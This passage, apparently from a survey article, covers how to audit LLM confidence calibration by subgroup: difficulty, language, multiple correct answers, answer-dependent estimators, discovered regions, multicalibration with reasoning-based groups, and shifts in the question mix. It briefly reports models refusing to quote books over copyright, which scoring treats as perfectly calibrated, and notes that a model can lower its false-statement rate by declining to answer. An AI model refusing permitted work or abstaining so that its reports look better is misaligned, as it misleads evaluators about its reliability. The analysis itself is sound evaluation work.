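The three methods can give very different results for the same model. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 variants of them on 12,000 factual questions. On questions with a single correct answer, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was right 48% of the time. Its average confidence was 95% when it stated a number, 79% when it judged its answer true or false, and 51% when the researchers measured agreement among its answers. A calibration audit is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the method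 used to measure confidence.

Token probabilities also become misleading if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with GPT-4o and two Llama models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. In their study, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better.

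### What could serve as a subgroup

A hospital's data come with columns such as age and sex, and an auditor can start from those. A question to a language model has no columns, and countless properties of its text could define a group. These are the main candidates so far:

| Property | How an auditor can determine it | Available before grading? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | exam label, or a program that sorts questions | yes |
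| Language | from the text | yes |
| Difficulty | a formula, or results from human exams | yes |
| Difficulty | the model's own errors | no |
| Number of correct answers | the answer key | yes, but not for users' questions |
| Wording of the prompt | the auditor sets it | yes |
| Cluster of similar questions | embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers | yes |
| Features of the reasoning | word counts, or a second model that reads the text | yes |

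An auditor can group questions by the model's written reasoning, which exists before anyone grades the answer, but not by the model's own errors, which are the outcomes under test. An auditor could also group questions by other models' errors, but that requires an answer key, so a user could not tell whether a new question was hard.

### Difficulty

Michael and colleagues, at Berkeley and the University of Southern California, designed a test called LifeEval whose difficulty can be set in advance. The model is given a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the probability that each guess is right, so the researchers can compare the stated confidence with a known probability, which is almost never possible in a calibration audit. They can also make a question harder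 by narrowing the range.

They tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on LifeEval and five other sets of questions, and registered their plan of analysis beforehand. Averaged over all the sets, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. On LifeEval, the direction of the error depended on the difficulty:

| Permitted error | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
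|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists have long called this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the others, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. They too became more overconfident as the questions got harder, but an auditor who pooled all the questions would have seen almost nothing wrong, because the models' average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%.

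The pattern was similar on the other question sets, where the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading passages. This comparison is weaker evidence because the sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, and because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the results. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. If the models tended to garble their answers to the hardest puzzles, the true overconfidence was greater.

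### When the auditor writes the groups

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses its four question categories as the groups: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The first author wrote the 200 multiple-choice questions, which are private. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability each time.

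The Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals, and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so this comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion.

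The results by category are more informative. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial questions and the wording of books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave 25% confidence but were right much more often, presumably because some wrong options looked less plausible. With 50 questions per category, though, the standard error of an accuracy can be as large as 7 percentage points, and asking the same questions three times reduces it only a little.

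Several models declined to quote books because of copyright, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A random answer to a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so every refusal counts as perfectly calibrated. A model that refused most of the questions about books would look well calibrated on them regardless of what it knew.

### Language

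Earlier evidence on whether calibration varies by language was mixed. Imam found hardly any differences among 26 European languages, while another team found extra overconfidence in Swahili. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers more than 100 languages and eight families of models, suggests that the variation depends on how a model was trained. Models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, were well calibrated only in English. Aya, built for many languages from the start, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

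Such differences can affect even users who never see a probability. Some services let a small model answer first and pass the questions on which it is least confident to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with small models from three families. When they ranked all the questions together by confidence, the share sent to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Sending the same share from each language removed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. Unequal shares do not prove miscalibration, since a small model may be less accurate in one language than in another. But if it is overconfident in Urdu, ranking by confidence will leave more of its Urdu mistakes uncorrected.

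### Several correct answers

Wang and colleagues varied the number of correct answers by changing details such as the range of years in "Name one person who received this award between these years". Every question has one, two, four or six correct answers. More correct answers made the questions easier, but confidence fell. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| | One correct answer | Two | Four | Six |
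|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from judging true or false | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Agreement looks like the best method on questions with one correct answer, where its confidence is only 3 points too high, but on questions with six it is 26 points too low. Suppose a model is asked 20 times for a headache drug and answers acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen twelve times and something wrong twice. The method gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 30%, although it is a correct answer, because every other answer counts as a sign of doubt. The problem was worse for larger models, which can give more of the correct answers and so spread their responses more widely. Between questions with one correct answer and those with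 six, confidence from agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of several likely answers instead of looking at one. An auditor with an answer key can also group questions by their number of correct answers and check calibration in each group. A user usually has no key, so a warning that "confidence is too low on questions with six correct answers" is hard to act on.

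### Wording, and estimators that ignore the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models and four sets of English factual questions. They put each question in ten equivalent wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The wording made little difference. On the two question sets reported in most detail, the standard deviation across wordings averaged between 1 and 11 points, depending on the method. But the changes in wording were mild, and the result may not carry over to long conversations or other languages.

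A bigger problem was that most methods gave nearly the same confidence to different answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show why ordinary calibration measures miss this. For each of 100,000 questions, they drew a random difficulty, which set the probability that each of ten generated answers was right. An estimator that assigned this probability to all ten answers, regardless of their content, had an expected calibration error of 0.01.

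That estimator would pass an audit on any group defined by the question alone, but not on every group defined by the answers. The simulation treats all wrong answers to a question as the same answer, so among questions with a probability of 70%, about 95% of the answers that agree with the majority of the ten are right. The estimator still assigns them 70%. An auditor testing whether a confidence score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones therefore needs some groups that depend on the model's answers.

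### Searching without a list

The groups so far all came from somebody's idea of what might matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for badly calibrated regions without any such idea. They train a program to place questions on a map so that questions with similar calibration errors end up near each other. At any point x on the map, the estimated error is a weighted average of the errors nearby,

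δ(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · (yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(x),

where the weight wᵢ(x) is larger the closer question i is to x. The program could cheat by giving every question a place of its own, in which case δ would just repeat each question's outcome. A penalty for having too few neighbours prevents this. The program learns the map from one part of the data and the researchers measure the errors on another, so the groups are not post hoc for the data that judge them.

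They applied the method to 12 base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) on four sets of questions or preference judgements. For each of the 48 combinations of model and data, the method found one overconfident region and one underconfident region. In 18 combinations, the calibration error in the worse region was at least 6 points above the error for the whole set, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. In several model families, calibration varied more from one kind of input to another as model size increased, which is a reason to doubt that larger models will make subgroup audits unnecessary.

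The regions can also guide a correction. Raising or lowering confidence according to δ reduced the error in both kinds of region without harming the cases that were already well calibrated, which recalibration by the score alone often made worse. An auditor can certify "the cases that this program places in region A", and a user can run the program to see whether a new question falls in that region, but neither can say what the region's questions have in common without further work.

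### Multicalibrated confidence in 2024

A developer can correct a model's confidence on a list of groups with the same kind of algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues devised for risk scores. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues did this early on in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They had no ready-made groups, so they created some by clustering prompts by their embeddings, and others by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt has to do with mathematics or is ambiguous.

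The standard algorithm overfitted because some combinations of group and confidence contained very few cases. Detommaso and colleagues therefore corrected larger slices, each containing all of a group's cases whose confidence was above or below some value, and stopped as soon as the squared error on held-out data no longer fell.

On 16 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, multicalibration reduced the mean squared calibration error from 0.091 to 0.023, averaged over the subjects and four small models. Taking square roots gives gaps of about 30 and 15 percentage points. The algorithm had not seen the subject labels, although some of the yes-or-no questions may have covered similar subjects. A simple rescaling of the confidence, with two fitted numbers and no groups, reduced the error to 0.027, so most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration and multicalibration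 added a little more.

### Groups based on the reasoning

In October 2026, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They used Qwen3-8B and obtained its starting confidence by asking it whether its answer was true or false. They clustered the questions into topic groups, with 39 groups for MMLU. A second model, Gemma4-31B, then read each piece of reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats several answers as plausible, or takes back an earlier claim.

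In one example, a predictor corrected by topic gave 70% to 80% confidence to 87 answers on computer security. It looked well calibrated on them, with 76% confidence and 75% accuracy. For 34 of the answers, the reasoning had treated several options as plausible, and only 17 of the 34 were right. Of the other 53, 48 were right. The example illustrates how errors can cancel within a topic, but it is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce a result as bad as 17 out of 34 about once in a thousand times, and the example could be picked from several thousand combinations of topic, question and confidence level.

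The effect on all held-out questions is much better evidence. The table gives Brier scores, along with the score for always stating the model's overall accuracy, which is that accuracy times one minus itself:

| Question set | Accuracy | Always state the accuracy | Recalibrated, no groups | Topic groups | Topic and reasoning groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
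| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15% compared with topics alone. On the two exam sets, recalibration without groups was barely better than predicting the overall accuracy for every answer, so the original confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right, and nearly all the useful information came from the groups. Groups that were easier to compute also helped, but less. Fedorova and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.118 on MMLU using only the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think".

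The method was also tested on groups left out of the fitting. Confidence was corrected on the reasoning groups alone and then audited by topic. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the mean squared error within topics was 0.027 with recalibration alone, 0.018 with the correction, and 0.015 with fitting on the topics themselves. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, the corresponding errors were 0.041, 0.032 and 0.009. In the worst PopQA topic, the error remaining after the correction corresponds to a gap of 44 points. The correction therefore gave most of the improvement that fitting on the topics gave on MMLU-Pro, but less than a third of it on PopQA, so a developer who cares about a topic should still include it in the fitting.

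The written reasoning only has to be related to the errors, and need not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But that relation could change when a developer retrains the model, and an auditor can form these groups only if the developer discloses the reasoning.

### What developers mean by calibration

In system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for new models, the word "calibration" does not always refer to probabilities. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes of the "timing and calibration" of the model's engagement with potentially harmful requests, meaning how well its response fits the request. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty, meaning that the model expresses suitable uncertainty and does not guess when its confidence is low.

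A reader cannot learn from either meaning how often answers given at 70% confidence are right. A low rate of false statements doesn't show this either, since a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer. A reader who wants to use a card as a calibration certificate should look for a table of stated confidence against accuracy, and then for which groups were checked, who chose them, and when.

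The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example for the last point, although it concerns alignment tests. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to clarify, among other things, which tests it had constructed after training. It also warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A calibration report would be much easier to interpret if it included the same two statements.

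### A certificate for one published result

Fedorova and colleagues report enough about Qwen3-8B on MMLU to calculate a rough certificate. After correction on topics and reasoning, the mean squared error in the worst of the 39 topics was 0.030, with a standard error of 0.015. Adding two standard errors gives 0.060, whose square root is about 25 percentage points.

With corrected confidence, Qwen3-8B has a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy of at most 25 points in each of 39 topic groups, measured over ten bands of confidence. These bounds apply to questions drawn in the same way as the 4,126 held-out MMLU questions and answered with the same prompts and settings. Each group makes up at least about 1% of such questions, and a program formed the groups from the text of other questions. All 39 bounds hold together with roughly 95% statistical confidence.

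The confidence level is approximate, because adding two standard errors suits an average better than a maximum. The true errors are probably smaller than 25 points, since measured error tends to be too high for topics with few questions. The average over topics was 0.010, or about 10 points.

Even so, a gap of 50 points in a band that holds a quarter of a topic's questions would be consistent with the certificate. The certificate does not cover topics below the minimum size, or combinations of a topic with a feature of the reasoning, such as the one in the computer security example. It applies to only one version of one small model. MMLU is also public, so a model may have been trained on some of the answers and do better on those questions than on new ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept their questions private for that reason.

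### When the mix of questions changes

After release, users will ask different questions from those in the audit. If only the proportions of the groups change, a certificate by group remains useful. Suppose the groups do not overlap. Let e_g be the error in group g among cases with prediction v, and π_g the group's new share of those cases. The new overall error at v is

E( y | p(x) = v ) − v = Σ over g of π_g · e_g,

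a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them.

A certificate for the whole population has no such protection. In the 4,000-question example, the constant 70% was right overall because the strong and weak cells were equally common. Suppose that after release English medicine and other-language law each make up 40% of questions, and the two strong cells 10% each. Accuracy falls to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, so the stated 70% is 12 points too high. Half the questions are still in English and half are still about law, so monitoring language and subject separately will not reveal the change. A predictor that gives each cell its own accuracy stays calibrated under this shift.

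The protection disappears if the questions within a group change as well. Fedorova and colleagues fitted their corrections on one set of questions and used them on another. Some of the resulting Brier scores were:

| Fitted on | Used on | No correction | Topic groups | Topic and reasoning groups | Same groups, fitted on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
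| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.269 | 0.112 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.169 | 0.109 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.259 | 0.109 |

Corrections carried over well between the two sets of exam questions. But corrections fitted on PopQA, where the model is usually wrong, lowered its confidence far too much on MMLU, where it is usually right. This was the only one of the twelve transfers in which using topic and reasoning groups together did worse than no correction. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups helped in all twelve, and reasoning groups alone usually did better still. An expression of doubt probably means much the same in any subject, but a cluster of trivia questions may have no counterpart in an exam.

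Users can also change the mix of prompts on purpose. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply to prompts like those in the calibration data, not to prompts designed to defeat the predictor.

Checking for a change in the overall average takes fairly few graded answers. With 200 from current users, an auditor would detect the 12-point error in the example about 95% of the time. Rechecking each of 39 topics would take thousands of graded answers.
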